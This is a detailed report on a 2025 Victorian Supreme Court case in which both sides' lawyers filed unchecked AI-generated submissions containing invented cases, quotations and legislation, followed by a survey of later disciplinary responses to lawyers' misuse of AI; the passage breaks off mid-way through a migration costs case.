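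Of the lawyers surveyed, 29.1% had read the court guidelines, which were then about ten months old, but 96% agreed that lawyers have a duty to make sure their use of AI complies with their professional obligations. The Victorian Law Reform Commission took these figures from an early version of the results. The Legal Services Research Centre's *Generative AI Use in the Legal Profession* (2026), the final version, gives the share who agreed as 95%.

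Lawyers who used AI in their work, 37% of the total, were somewhat better informed than the rest:

| | AI users | Non-users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read the court guidelines | 38% | 25% | 29% |
| Had read the regulators' joint statement | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Had read at least one of the two | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Had some AI training in the past year | 72% | 38% | 50% |

The weighting can't fully correct for a response rate this low. Lawyers who answer a regulator's survey probably also read more of what the regulator sends them, in which case the true share who had read the guidelines was lower than 29%. But the survey closed four months before GR's lawyers needed their outline and ten weeks before *Ayinde*, so more lawyers may have read them by July.

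The published results don't show how many barristers or criminal lawyers had read them. Only 15% of barristers and 20% of criminal lawyers used AI, much lower than the average. Among all users, 65% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, far more than used any specialised legal product. Despite the court's advice, 40% used AI for legal research and case analysis, but only 6% used it to prepare court documents.

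### Missing warnings or old habits

These figures could suggest that lawyers lacked warning. The court's guidelines had been available for months but had clearly not been publicised well enough. Three in five lawyers had read neither document, and 32% of the lawyers who didn't use AI gave the absence of clear legal and ethical guidelines as a reason.

But lawyers did not need the guidelines to know about the danger or their duty to the court. In the census, more lawyers recognised inaccuracy as a risk of AI than almost any other risk, and those who used AI recognised it about as often as those who didn't. A barrister who cites a judgment is telling the court that it exists, and the duty to get that right is much older than AI.

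The other reading is that lawyers knew of the problem and carried on as before. The Legal Services Research Centre found that 89% of lawyers who used AI took some step to ensure accuracy. Three quarters cross-checked the law against other sources, but only half checked specifically for hallucinations. Some of the others may still have caught invented cases, because anyone who looks up a case to check the law will notice if it isn't there. The figures are also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

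The census can't show whether the guidelines changed anything, because the published results don compare how carefully readers and non-readers checked their citations. Even if they did, any difference might only mean that careful lawyers are more likely to read guidelines. The English judges had better grounds for their view that guidance alone isn't enough, but they were reasoning from two cases in which it failed, and cases in which it worked would go unnoticed.

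The second reading fits GR's case better. According to CBS News, the defence lawyers explained that they had checked the first citations, found them accurate and assumed that the others were too. So they knew that citations need checking but didn't check them all. In *Mata*, the lawyer who signed the filing trusted the research of a colleague he had worked with for more than 25 years. Lawyers have always saved time by checking only some citations and by trusting colleagues, but a colleague's mistakes seldom included an invented case.

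It also means that guidance aimed at AI users can fail to reach the person who most needs it. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* hadn't used ChatGPT himself. Barristers who don't use AI have little reason to read guidelines about it, and only a quarter of non-users in the census had read any. But they can still sign a document containing law that someone else's AI tool made up.

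## How the false submissions were filed, caught and replaced

In paragraphs 61 to 76 of his judgment, which Meredith reprints, Elliott explained how false material reached the court. The events ran from 30 July to 14 August 2025, but most happened on Tuesday 12 August. That day the defence admitted that its first document was wrong, sent a replacement that was also wrong, and then explained that it had used AI.

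### The joint document

On Wednesday 30 July the court emailed both sides about the gap in section 24(1), which does not expressly let a judge remand a child in youth justice custody (hold them there until a later hearing). Elliott wanted an outline of argument on where he could send GR if he declared him liable to supervision. The two sides were to file a joint outline by 4pm on Wednesday 6 August, or separate outlines by the same time if they disagreed.

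The defence sent a draft to the prosecution for approval. Elliott recorded that the prosecution's barristers and solicitors reviewed it on receipt, but not when it arrived. At 4.38pm on Tuesday 5 August the prosecution emailed the defence that "we agree with the position expressed in the submissions you provided", and invited GR's solicitors to file the document and note the prosecution's agreement.

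In the same email, the prosecution said it planned to file its own submissions about the whole process, and set out a passage they would include. In it, the prosecution agreed with the defence that Elliott could remand GR in a youth justice centre under section 24(1)(e), which allows "any other order the court thinks appropriate". So the prosecutors had at least considered the answer, and real words in the Act supported it.

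Sixteen minutes later, at 4.54pm, a partner in GR's law firm emailed Elliott's associates, the barristers on both sides and the prosecution's solicitors. The partner attached the document as the agreed position of both sides, and the firm filed it shortly afterwards. No barrister or solicitor from either side had signed the document, which was titled "Submissions on Custodial Remand under s 24" of the Act.

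Under the Supreme Court's guidelines, which the Children's Court of Victoria (2026) reprints in full, signing a document for filing amounts to stating that the people who prepared it consider it accurate and complete. The missing signatures excused nobody, because the guidelines also hold lawyers responsible for documents they file or rely on. But without a signature, no name on the document showed who, if anyone, had taken on checking it.

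When the partner sent the email, the lawyers still had 23 hours until the deadline and more than a week until the hearing. Elliott mentions no correction from either side before his associates wrote to them.

The document cited several judgments as decisions of the Supreme Court of Victoria and included what looked like direct quotations from them. It also attributed invented quotations to two real documents. Ye (2025) explains in *AI-generated errors delay justice* that one was the minister's second reading speech for the 1997 bill that became the mental impairment Act. The other was the Victorian Law Reform Commission's report on that Act.

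A false quotation from a real document can be harder to catch than an invented judgment, because a hurried reader may stop checking once they find the document. They will find the error only if they also look for the quoted words. That is easy here, because anyone can search the online text of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Crimes (Mental Impairment and Unfitness to be Tried) Act 1997*.

### Tuesday 12 August

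While preparing for Wednesday's hearing, the court could not find some of the sources. On Tuesday morning the associates emailed the parties and asked for copies of the cases, the speech and the Commission's report.

Nathwani answered the associates' email later the same morning. He admitted that the submissions were wrong, wrote that the citations "do not exist", took full responsibility, apologised and promised an amended version. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the lawyers had answered a similar demand by filing excerpts from invented judgments.

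According to Elliott's summary, Nathwani also wrote in that email that the cases were incorrectly cited and did not apply to GR's case. This is puzzling, because both descriptions imply that the cases existed. Perhaps some of the citations led to real judgments on other subjects, as false citations sometimes do. Elliott did not discuss this and afterwards wrote simply of "the non-existent cases".

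Early in the afternoon Nathwani emailed the revised submissions, this time on behalf of "The Accused" alone. He told the associates that the prosecution was aware of the contents and did not want to add anything, and he apologised again. The revised submissions no longer contained the invented cases or the false quotations from the speech and the report.

The court's reply acknowledged that the defence had filed the first document and that Nathwani had taken responsibility for it. But the lawyers had presented it as a joint document, so the court directed both sides to explain, together or separately, how they had come to file it.

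Later that afternoon, Nathwani explained that the defence had used AI to help with the joint submissions. It had checked the initial citations, found them accurate and wrongly assumed that the later ones were correct too. On that basis it had sent the draft to the prosecution. He again took responsibility for the "fault" and apologised without reservation.

Woods reported that the defence admitted using AI when the court couldn't locate the material, which is broadly right but omits a step. The request for copies led Nathwani to admit that the cases did not exist. In Elliott's account, AI came up only after the court had demanded an explanation, and the associates already had the revised version by then. If the associates had known about the AI when they received that version, they would have had good reason to check every reference in it, including any to legislation.

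The prosecution sent an explanation the same afternoon, saying it had not checked the document "because we ultimately agreed with the conclusion at paragraph 20". It conceded that it should have checked all the references in any document it was given, called the position unsatisfactory and apologised. Woods reported that the prosecutor said in court the next day he had not read the defence's references and citations. This is consistent with Elliott's statement that the prosecution reviewed the draft, if the prosecutors read the argument but not the sources.

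The explanation was candid, but it was a poor reason for not checking. Two sides can agree on the right answer and still give the judge false grounds for it. A court doesn't gain a power just because both parties believe it has one, so Elliott had to work out for himself what section 24(1) allowed. He had asked for the outline to help him do that.

### The made-up legislation

The revised version referred to legislation that did not exist. It also described Parliament inserting a provision into the 1997 Act and later repealing it, though no such provision had ever existed. Elliott wrote that neither the defence's barristers nor the prosecution's had properly reviewed the document.

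An invented repeal is harder to spot than an invented judgment. A search that fails to find a judgment warns the lawyer that something may be wrong. But a repealed provision should be missing from the current Act, so its absence seems to confirm the claim, and the lawyer has to check the history of amendments to test it. A false amendment to this Act would also have seemed plausible, because Parliament really had amended it in 2014 to deal with children.

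Such an error could have misled the judge about the question he had asked. Courts sometimes interpret a section by looking at what Parliament has added to or removed from an Act. If Parliament had once expressly allowed judges to send children to youth justice centres and then removed that power, a court might doubt that the general words of section 24(1)(e) still allowed it. Elliott did not say what the supposed provision covered, so this example is hypothetical.

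He attributed the false legislation to AI but did not explain how it got into the revised version. The revised version dropped the cases, the speech and the report that the associates had asked about, so the lawyers may have cut those parts from the first document and left other false passages in place. Or they may have used AI again to write new material. Elliott's account slightly favours the second explanation, because he mentions false legislation only when discussing the revised version. The associates had been looking up the sources in the first document and would probably have noticed a missing statute there too.

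Either explanation is worse for the lawyers than the original mistake. On 5 August they might have said that they did not expect the tool to invent anything, but by the afternoon of 12 August both sides knew that it had invented judgments and quotations in this case. The hearing was the next day, so they were short of time, but nobody had set them an early-afternoon deadline.

The court raised the errors at the start of the hearing on Wednesday 13 August, with GR present. Woods reported that Nathwani offered his "genuine and sincere apologies" and that the prosecutor also apologised. Everyone agreed that the defence should have another chance to file submissions without AI-generated inaccuracies. The hearing therefore resumed on Thursday, after the defence had filed a further version, and GR waited an extra day for his verdict.

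### How news reports merged the two failures

The defence removed the fake cases and quotations from its submissions on Tuesday afternoon, but the false legislation remained on Wednesday morning. If the revised version had been accurate, the hearing could probably have finished that day as planned. Many accounts describe a single failure involving fake cases and quotations. CBS News mentioned only those errors and wrote that they caused the 24-hour delay.

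Merging the two documents also confuses who submitted each one. GR's solicitors filed the one with the fake quotations and judgments. Nathwani, the barrister, sent the court the revised version himself, and it contained the false legislation. Euronews (2025) reported that the barrister had filed the fake quotations and judgments, and Ye wrote much the same. Even the Children's Court of Victoria's summary, in a research paper for lawyers, covers only the fake cases and quotations.

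Woods distinguished between the two failures in her report on the day of the judgment, but the report has its own errors. She quotes Elliott as mentioning "an act that was appealed", but the written judgment refers to a provision that the submissions described as repealed. The Guardian's *Judge criticises lawyers acting for boy accused of murder* (2025), a version of the same agency report, omits those words. Both versions also quote the court's guidelines as forbidding uses of AI that "directly" mislead others in the case, but the word in the guidelines is "indirectly".

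It would be more serious if the prosecution had repeated the false material in a document of its own, but it is unclear whether it did. Woods and the Children's Court of Victoria both wrote that prosecutors based their own submissions on the defence's. Elliott recorded only that the prosecution intended to file its own submissions and that they would agree with the defence about section 24(1)(e). He did not write that the prosecution copied any false citation.

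Looking up the name of every case would have caught the invented judgments, but not the invented provision or the false quotations from a real speech.

### Who could have checked

Counting solicitors and barristers separately, four groups of lawyers could have checked the first version before the court read it. Elliott's account, with Woods's report of what the court heard about GR's barristers, gives this picture:

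| | First version, 5 August | Revised version, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| The person who used the AI tool | Unknown; the defence checked only the initial citations | Unknown, as is whether anyone used AI again |
| GR's solicitors | Emailed the document to the court and filed it unsigned | Elliott does not describe their part |
| GR's barristers | Did not properly check it | Nathwani emailed it to the court; the barristers had not properly reviewed it |
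| Prosecution barristers | Reviewed the draft and agreed with it, without checking the references | Did not properly review it |
| Prosecution solicitors | Reviewed the draft and agreed with it, without checking the references | Elliott does not describe their part |
| The judge and his associates | Looked for the sources, could not find some and asked for copies | Raised the false legislation at the start of the hearing |

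The four groups were not independent checks on the citations, because each could suppose that another had done the work. A solicitor might expect a senior barrister to have read the cases, and a barrister might expect the person who prepared the draft to have found them in a database. The defence could easily have taken the prosecution's email of 4.38pm as a sign that a second team had been through the document. Nobody gave these reasons to the court, but they are common when several people share a task. If each group had worked independently and had an even chance of catching the false citations, all four would have missed them only about 6% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

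In an ordinary dispute, an opponent looks up the authorities, as the airline's lawyers did in *Mata*. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's review of court cases involving AI, describes an Australian example. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, a solicitor filed citations and quotations that ChatGPT had made up, and the opposing party identified the problem.

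The prosecution had no reason to look for faults, because a fake judgment supporting the judge's power helped its position as much as the defence's. Its agreement also made the document look more trustworthy, because both sides appeared to have endorsed every source, although the prosecution had checked none of them.

Under Elliott's email of 30 July, the parties would have filed separate outlines if they had disagreed. Each would presumably have done its own research, and the associates would have had two lists of authorities on the same narrow question. It would have looked strange if the defence's outline cited a Supreme Court decision directly on the point and the prosecution's didn't mention it. Each side would also have had a week to read the other's outline before the hearing.

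Inviting joint submissions may still have been reasonable, since they save time and show a judge which points are in dispute. The prosecution could have agreed with the conclusion and still looked up the cases, as it later accepted it should have done. Agreeing removed its incentive to check, but it still had a duty to do so and access to legal databases.

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession warns that both judges and opposing parties may fail to detect the use of AI. Its review could include only cases in which someone noticed or suspected AI use and a court put that on record, so it cannot be used to estimate how often opponents miss false citations.

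The court caught both sets of errors after the lawyers on both sides had missed them. It caught the second set within a day of receiving the revised submissions. Elliott did not say who at the court found the false legislation.

### Checking the first few citations

The defence said it had checked the initial citations and assumed the rest were correct. This common shortcut fails when the false citations come later. Suppose a document cites eight authorities and only the last three are false. (Elliott gave no such numbers for GR's case.) A lawyer who checked the first five, more than half the list, would find nothing wrong.

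Checking a random selection of the citations would be better. The first one chosen has a 5 in 8 chance of being real. If it is, the second has a 4 in 7 chance, and if both are real, the third has a 3 in 6 chance. Multiplying these gives 10/56, so a random check of three would miss all the false citations about 18% of the time.

| Citations checked | Chance of missing every false one, checking from the top | Chance of missing every false one, choosing at random |
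|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 36% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 2% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Random checking still isn't good enough for a court document. If only one of the eight citations were false, a random check of three would miss it 63% of the time. Even when a check finds a false citation, the lawyer has to check the rest, because a random three would include all three false ones only once in 56 tries. Sampling is useful for estimating the error rate in thousands of items, but a barrister is vouching for each citation, and checking all eight means looking up only five more than the lawyer in the example did.

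Checking only the first few citations makes more sense when a person has done the research. A careful colleague who gets the first five right has probably looked up the other three too, having researched all eight the same way. A language model predicts each citation separately and does better with famous cases than with obscure ones. Legal arguments often begin with well-known general law and reach the narrow point later, so the errors may well be concentrated near the end, where someone checking from the top is least likely to find them. It is not known whether that happened in GR's case.

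In the explanation, "initial" may mean the first citations in the document or an early set that the defence checked before adding more. If it means the early set, the mistake was to treat the document as checked after its contents had changed. Lawyers can guard against this by checking the final version again, including any passage added to fix an earlier error. That check would also have caught the false legislation in the revised submissions.

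### What the record leaves out

Elliott's paragraphs on AI don't state which system was used, who used it, what that person typed or what the system produced. It may have been a general chatbot or a product for lawyers, and it may or may not have been able to search for documents.

Published accounts differ on who prepared the first version. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession attributes it to the instructing solicitors, while Euronews mentions only the barrister. Elliott wrote that the solicitors filed it and that Nathwani took responsibility for it, but neither fact establishes who wrote it or used the AI tool.

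The missing instructions to the tool matter because different requests lead to different mistakes. A language model asked for supporting cases may invent some. Someone who asks it only to shorten or polish a draft may not expect new citations, and so may not check for them. The instructions might also have contained private details about GR. The court's guidelines warn that information entered into an outside program may not stay private, but there is no evidence of what the lawyers entered.

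Elliott also did not record whether the defence told the prosecution about the AI when it sent the draft. Under the guidelines, parties should ordinarily tell each other when they have used AI. The prosecutors' decision to check nothing is harder to excuse if they knew. If they didn't, the defence had left out information that might have prompted them to look up the cases.

Elliott's paragraphs on AI don't list or count the invented judgments, or reproduce the false quotations. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the citations was false or how strongly the invented passages supported the lawyers' argument. The omission also prevents legal databases from copying the fake cases from the judgment, as two databases did with a fake case from *Mata*.

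## The verdict and what the judge said about AI

When the hearing resumed on Thursday 14 August 2025, Elliott had a third version of the defence's submissions, which contained no invented law. He gave his verdict that day, decided where GR would stay until the next hearing, and spent 20 paragraphs of the judgment on the lawyers' use of AI.

### Where GR would stay

Elliott accepted the psychiatrists' evidence, found GR not guilty because of mental impairment and declared him liable to supervision. Woods reported that the boy had to remain at a youth justice centre until the supervision hearing in November.

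Elliott noted that Victoria, unlike New South Wales, had no adolescent psychiatric unit that could take GR, a gap that better legal research could not have fixed. He said the boy would continue to receive antipsychotic treatment in youth justice.

The Act has detailed rules for people already on a supervision order. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *An overview of the CMIA*, they can, for example, apply for leave or transfer to another state. GR was not yet on such an order, so his placement depended on section 24(1).

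### Whether the false submissions reached the right answer

Both sides argued that Elliott could send GR to a youth justice centre under section 24(1)(e), which allows "any other order the court thinks appropriate". There were arguments against relying on those words, although they look wide enough. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not use general words to take away people's liberty. They also tend to read a general phrase that follows a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. And Parliament had written express rules for children in 2014 but gave them only to the Children's Court, which could suggest that it did not intend the Supreme Court to have them.

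None of these arguments is very strong. Under the Act, courts are clearly meant to hold some people in custody before making a supervision order, so the doubt was only about where. A youth justice centre is similar to the other places where a court can hold someone. The gap in the 2014 rules looks more like an oversight than a decision. *A specialised approach to the application of the CMIA*, a chapter of the Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2014 report, was about the Children's Court, and its proposals included letting that court make fixed-term "therapeutic supervision orders" after a verdict like GR's. It would be odd if the Supreme Court, which tries the most serious charges, had fewer suitable places to send a child than the Children's Court.

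Elliott evidently accepted that he had the power, because he used it. Neither Woods nor the Children's Court of Victoria's *Research Materials* (2026), which summarises the case for lawyers, reports which words of section 24(1) he relied on, so his reasoning may have differed from the lawyers'. But their submissions, despite the false citations, were right that a judge could send GR to a youth justice centre.

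That did not make the invented citations acceptable. Real authorities would have shown Elliott how other judges had read the section, or that no judge had faced the question before. A judge who knows that a point is new will usually take more care over it and explain his reasoning more fully, but invented decisions can hide the fact that it is new.

Later courts also follow a judgment's reasoning, not only its result. If Elliott had adopted the false authorities, the next lawyer acting for a mentally ill child could have cited his judgment for law that a language model had made up. The mistake would have been harder to discover because the result was right and both sides had what they wanted, so neither would have had a reason to appeal.

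The lawyers didn't need the invented cases, because the prosecution had made the argument in one sentence of its 5 August email, using real words from the Act. That sentence would have been more useful to the judge than the entire document the prosecution approved.

### What Elliott expected of lawyers

Elliott called the way events had unfolded "unsatisfactory" and acknowledged that this might be an understatement. In paragraphs 77 to 80, which Meredith reprints, he set out what courts expect of lawyers who use AI.

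He started from the principle that judges must be able to rely on what barristers tell them, which he called "fundamental to the due administration of justice". Barristers who use AI without overseeing it carefully, he wrote, seriously undermine the court's ability to deliver justice in good time and at a reasonable cost. His concern was partly practical, because a judge who can't trust the citations has to check every one, and the court then does the lawyers' work at public expense.

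Elliott did not ban AI, but he wrote that using it is unacceptable unless someone has "independently and thoroughly verified" what it produced. He didn't define those words, but the facts of the case make their meaning fairly clear. "Thoroughly" must rule out checking only the initial citations, as the defence did. "Independently" most naturally means checking against something other than the AI system's own output, such as the judgment itself in a legal database. It could also mean that a second person should do the checking, but nothing else in the four paragraphs supports that reading.

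The standard applies to everything the AI produces, not only citations, so it also covers the invented amendment and repeal in the revised submissions.

Elliott also wrote that barristers must take "full and ultimate responsibility" for any submissions made to the court. He did not limit this to submissions they wrote themselves or to the parts that came from AI, so a barrister can't excuse a false citation by saying that a solicitor or a junior found it. Solicitors who produce or file court documents have the same duty to verify them, so they can't blame the barrister either. Making each responsible for the whole document is meant to stop lawyers from assuming that somebody else has checked it.

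The paragraphs don't separately mention a side that only agrees to a document. But if prosecutors let a document be filed jointly, it becomes their submission too, and Elliott had already directed both sides to explain it. His phrase "counsel and their instructing solicitors in this case" is wide enough to include the prosecution's lawyers.

This standard is stricter than the Supreme Court's guidelines of May 2024. The guidelines say lawyers "should" check AI-generated text for errors, but Elliott treated unverified AI output as unacceptable in any court document.

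Elliott did not need these remarks to decide GR's case, so they don't bind other judges, but some have adopted them. In *Re Walker* (2025), a will dispute in which a solicitor had filed invented case references, Justice Moore of the same court repeated the verification standard and applied it to both solicitors and barristers. The Children's Court of Victoria quotes his reasons at length. In *Oberoi v Douglas* (2026), a judge of the Court of Appeal cited Elliott's paragraph on accuracy when dealing with a solicitor whose written case appeared to contain invented cases and quotations.

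Moore also made the standard more precise. The solicitor in *Re Walker* had responded to the court's concerns by correcting the name of one of her authorities. The corrected case was real, but it concerned a court making a will and had no bearing on her argument. Moore held that lawyers must confirm that an authority is relevant as well as accurately cited, so replacing an invented case with a real one of a similar name is not enough. Elliott had left this question open.

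### Earlier cases about lawyers

Elliott wrote that judges had commented before on the trouble AI can cause in court documents, but that the comments in the cases he cited were confined to people representing themselves. Footnote 33 of his judgment gives three cases, all from appeal courts:

| Case | Court | Where the comment appears |
|---|---|---|
| *Kaur v Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology* (2024) | Victorian Court of Appeal | One footnote |
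| *Nikolic v IDAZ09 Pty Ltd* (2025) | Victorian Court of Appeal | Four paragraphs |
| *May v Costaras* (2025) | New South Wales Court of Appeal | Sixteen paragraphs |

His remark covers only these three cases. Australian judges had already criticised lawyers for the same thing. The judge in *Oberoi* listed such cases, and at least two of them came before GR's. One was *Handa and Mallick*, a family law case from 2024, and another was *Valu*, the migration case in which a solicitor filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. The citation number for *Valu*, 95 in the court's series for 2025, places it early in that year.

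Elliott may have left these cases out because they came from federal courts. Every case on the *Oberoi* list did, except GR's case and *Re Walker*. He may also have been looking for guidance from appeal courts, whose comments carry more weight. He gave no reason in his judgment, and he never claimed that GR's lawyers were the first.

The omission still matters for judging the lawyers, because courts in Australia, New York and London had already caught other lawyers making this mistake. A barrister might have had some excuse for not expecting it if only people without legal training had made it before.

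### What he did not order

In the part of the judgment about AI, Elliott publicly criticised the lawyers but made no order against any of them. He did not make anyone pay costs, refer anyone to the regulator, issue a formal reprimand or find anyone in contempt of court. He wrote that it was regrettable to have to single out the lawyers at all.

He could have gone further, because the Supreme Court has an inherent supervisory jurisdiction, a power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. Moore used this power about three months later to reprimand the solicitor in *Re Walker*.

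The court had good reason to stop at criticising Nathwani. He had admitted the errors promptly and apologised, without blaming a junior, a solicitor or the software. Courts have an interest in rewarding this because they depend on lawyers to admit their mistakes, and lawyers have less reason to do so if a prompt admission brings the same penalty as a cover-up.

Punishing the lawyers would also have taken time, because a judge has to give them notice and a fair chance to respond first. GR still needed his lawyers to finish the hearing, and a dispute about their conduct could have delayed the verdict further or left him looking for new lawyers.

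Public criticism is also a serious consequence for a barrister. Moore observed in *Re Walker* that publishing reasons that identify a lawyer in itself significantly damages that lawyer's professional standing. Elliott's paragraphs on AI refer only to "GR's senior counsel", but news organisations in several countries published Nathwani's name.

There were also reasons to do more than criticise the lawyers. Nathwani was a King's Counsel, a title that courts and clients take as a sign that a barrister is among the most able and reliable in the profession. The case concerned the liberty of a mentally ill 16-year-old, who could not be expected to check his lawyers' work. The Supreme Court had warned lawyers about "made-up cases" fifteen months earlier. If criticism is enough even in this case, other lawyers may conclude that an apology will always be enough.

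The apology is also weaker evidence of candour because the revised submissions that came with it cited false legislation, the same kind of mistake as before.

A referral to the regulator would have started an investigation without deciding guilt, and that investigation could have established how the made-up legislation got into the revised version. The judge in *Oberoi* referred a solicitor because she could not determine how false material had got into the solicitor's document. The comparison is limited, because that solicitor had ignored the court's requests for an explanation, while GR's lawyers answered within hours.

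Criticism was probably enough for the first document. The arguments for a referral over the second seem stronger, though less so for the prosecution's lawyers, who didn't write it.

### How much harm it did

The clearest harm was a one-day delay. This was more serious for GR than for most litigants, because he was a boy with schizophrenia waiting to hear whether a court would find him guilty of murder. He also sat in the courtroom while the judge questioned his lawyers about their mistakes. There is no evidence of how this affected him.

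The court also did a good deal of extra work, including reading three versions of the submissions instead of one, and the lawyers on both sides had to attend for a second day. No source gives a figure for the cost. It would hardly have been noticeable in a murder trial of several weeks, but this was a short hearing in which the parties agreed about nearly everything.

Nothing suggests that the false material affected the verdict, and it doesn't seem to have affected GR's placement either. Elliott had accurate submissions before he ruled, and he ordered the placement that both sides had wanted.

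The errors did little harm because the court found them in time, and the lawyers can't take credit for that. The errors could have done more harm, but that shouldn't be treated as if it had happened. Elliott distinguished between the two. He warned that unsupervised AI use "would seriously undermine" the court's processes, but he did not write that GR had been denied justice.

### How accurately the press reported the judgment

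News reports correctly described the verdict, the AI-generated errors, the apologies and the judge's insistence on verification, but they were less reliable on tone and on who was at fault. Woods's report describes the judge as "spraying" and "slamming" the lawyers, but the written judgment is restrained. Woods's opening and The Guardian's headline both describe criticism of the boy's lawyers. The prosecution's part comes further down, so a reader who stopped early would not learn that both sides had failed to check.

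Woods quotes the judge as calling events "unsatisfactory" but leaves out his remark about understatement, which makes him sound milder than he was. She may have been quoting what he said in court, which may not match the written text.

She also changed the guidelines' word "indirectly" to "directly", which matters more. Lawyers were always forbidden to mislead a court directly. The guidelines added a warning about misleading it by accident through a program's unchecked work, as happened in GR's case. A lawyer who knew the guidelines only from the news could have concluded that an honest mistake did not breach them.

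Elliott delivered the judgment on 14 August 2025, and Meredith's article reprinting it appeared on 9 September. Some aggregator pages later misdated the episode to January 2026.

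## How lawyers have been disciplined since

Elliott criticised GR's lawyers but took no further action. Five days after his judgment, Victoria's regulator took away another lawyer's right to run his own firm because of AI-generated citations. Australian judges have since reprimanded lawyers, made one personally pay thousands of dollars and referred several to their regulators. The seriousness of the conduct only partly explains why these outcomes differ.

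### Who can impose what

A judge can criticise a lawyer in published reasons, as Elliott did, or make a personal costs order. In civil cases the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, but under a personal costs order the lawyer pays instead of the client, normally for work that the lawyer's mistakes caused.

A judge can also refer a lawyer to the regulator, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (VLSB+C), which makes its own decision. The Commissioner investigates lawyers and brings charges against them, and the Board controls practising certificates, the licences that lawyers need to work. Misuse of AI can amount to professional misconduct or to the less serious "unsatisfactory professional conduct", according to the VLSB+C's *Commissioner Update* (2025).

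The Commissioner brings charges in the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT). Lawyers Weekly's *4-month ban for Vic lawyer who played both sides* describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which VCAT reprimanded a lawyer whose firm had started a court case without definite instructions from the client. VCAT suspended him for about four and a half months and barred him from supervising other lawyers afterwards. It can also recommend that the Supreme Court remove someone from the roll of lawyers, which ends their career in law unless the court readmits them.

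| Response | Who can impose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | The judge in the case | GR's lawyers, 2025 |
| Personal costs order | The judge in the case | A migration lawyer, 2026 |
| Referral to the regulator | The judge in the case | The solicitor in *Dayal*, 2024 |
| Reprimand | A court with power to supervise lawyers, or VCAT | The solicitor in *Re Walker*, 2025 |
| Limits on a practising certificate | The Board or VCAT | The solicitor in *Dayal*, 2025 |

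The Supreme Court's 2026 practice note on AI also lists possible sanctions, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*.

### The Dayal case

"Mr Dayal" is the pseudonym a judge gave a Victorian solicitor. His case produced two judgments, *Handa and Mallick* and *Dayal*, and the blog post *No, Just No* (2024) reprints long extracts from both.

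On 19 July 2024 the solicitor appeared for a husband in the Federal Circuit and Family Court, standing in for another firm. Judge Amanda Humphreys paused the hearing so the two sides could negotiate, and asked whether either lawyer had authorities she could read in the meantime. The solicitor handed up a page listing four cases. Neither Humphreys nor her associates could find them, and the citations belonged to other cases. The associates asked him for copies, but he didn't provide any.

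When the hearing resumed, Humphreys asked the husband's lawyer whether he had used AI. He replied that the list came from LEAP, software for running a law practice, which he said included AI. Humphreys made sure that the husband could get independent advice about whether to keep his lawyer, which he did. The hearing had to continue the following week.

Humphreys gave the solicitor a month to argue against a referral. The solicitor apologised unconditionally and admitted that no lawyer had checked the list. He said he had not fully understood how the tool worked and had not meant to mislead anyone. By then he had voluntarily paid the other side's costs for the wasted hearing and told his insurer what had happened.

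According to the Law Gazette, Humphreys acknowledged the stress the lawyer had been under and thought he was unlikely to do it again. She still referred him, considering it in the public interest for the regulator to know about such problems because more lawyers were using AI in litigation. She wrote that her purpose was "not punitive".

The consequences were severe all the same. On 19 August 2025, 13 months after the hearing, the Board changed his practising certificate. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Statement on the ‘Mr Dayal’ matter* (2025) lists the effects:

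- He can no longer practise as a principal, the lawyer in charge of a firm.
- He can no longer handle trust money, which lawyers hold for clients.
- He can no longer operate his own law practice.
- He can work only as an employed solicitor.
- Another lawyer must supervise him for two years.
- He and the supervisor must report to the Board every three months during that time.

Much of this follows from the first item, because a lawyer who can't be a principal can't run a firm. He can still practise, but someone else must now oversee his work. The regulator called its action the first of its kind in Australia. It did not explain in its short statement how the Board weighed his apology and payment, or why the Board chose two years.

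### The reprimand in Re Walker

The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Re Walker* (2025) sets out its reasoning in much more detail. Seham Rizkallah, the principal of a small firm, acted for a widower who opposed his late wife's will. If the will proved valid, he wanted someone independent to carry it out instead of his wife's sister. Rizkallah's written submissions cited four authorities on that request.

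Justice Moore didn't recognise the four cases when he prepared for the trial, and neither his staff nor the court's library could find them. On 25 August 2025 his staff asked Rizkallah for copies. She replied the next morning with a corrected citation for one and a corrected name for another, and said she had been unable to obtain the other two. The library had meanwhile told Moore that none of the four existed as cited.

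In an affidavit the following day, Rizkallah disclosed that she had used an AI-assisted legal research tool her firm subscribed to. She had assumed that her subscription didn't cover the missing cases. In later submissions, her barrister named two tools, CourtAid and ChatGPT, and said Rizkallah had not known that they could hallucinate or that the court had guidelines. Rizkallah apologised and promised to check every citation against an authoritative database in future.

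Moore considered referring Rizkallah to the Commissioner. She argued that her conduct didn't warrant discipline, but that if he disagreed, he should deal with it himself. She was willing to accept a caution, a reprimand, a fine or an order to forgo up to $1,000 in costs and fees. Moore saw "little utility" in a referral because he already had the facts.

He found unsatisfactory professional conduct on two grounds. First, a principal who runs cases in the Supreme Court has to know its guidelines, which had been on the court's website for more than a year. Second, even without guidelines, a reasonably competent lawyer does not rely on authorities that nobody has read. He also found that the conduct was likely to reduce public confidence in the justice system.

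Moore reprimanded Rizkallah and imposed no fine or costs. He wrote that deterring other lawyers was a reason to impose a penalty, but that deterrence must "give way to proportion". The client had dropped the request on the first day of the trial, so the false cases had wasted little time. Rizkallah had apologised promptly, had no known record of misconduct and had been preparing in a hurry after taking over the case a few weeks earlier. She had also relied on a barrister, who had amended her draft and sent it back.

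### The migration lawyer's costs order

The third case, *Dey v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship (No 2)*, is from September 2026. A lawyer challenging a migration decision for a client cited six hallucinated authorities in his submissions. The client lost, and the minister asked for costs, including some from the lawyer personally. The lawyer's submission against having to pay, filed on 1 March 2026, contained another five hallucinated authorities.

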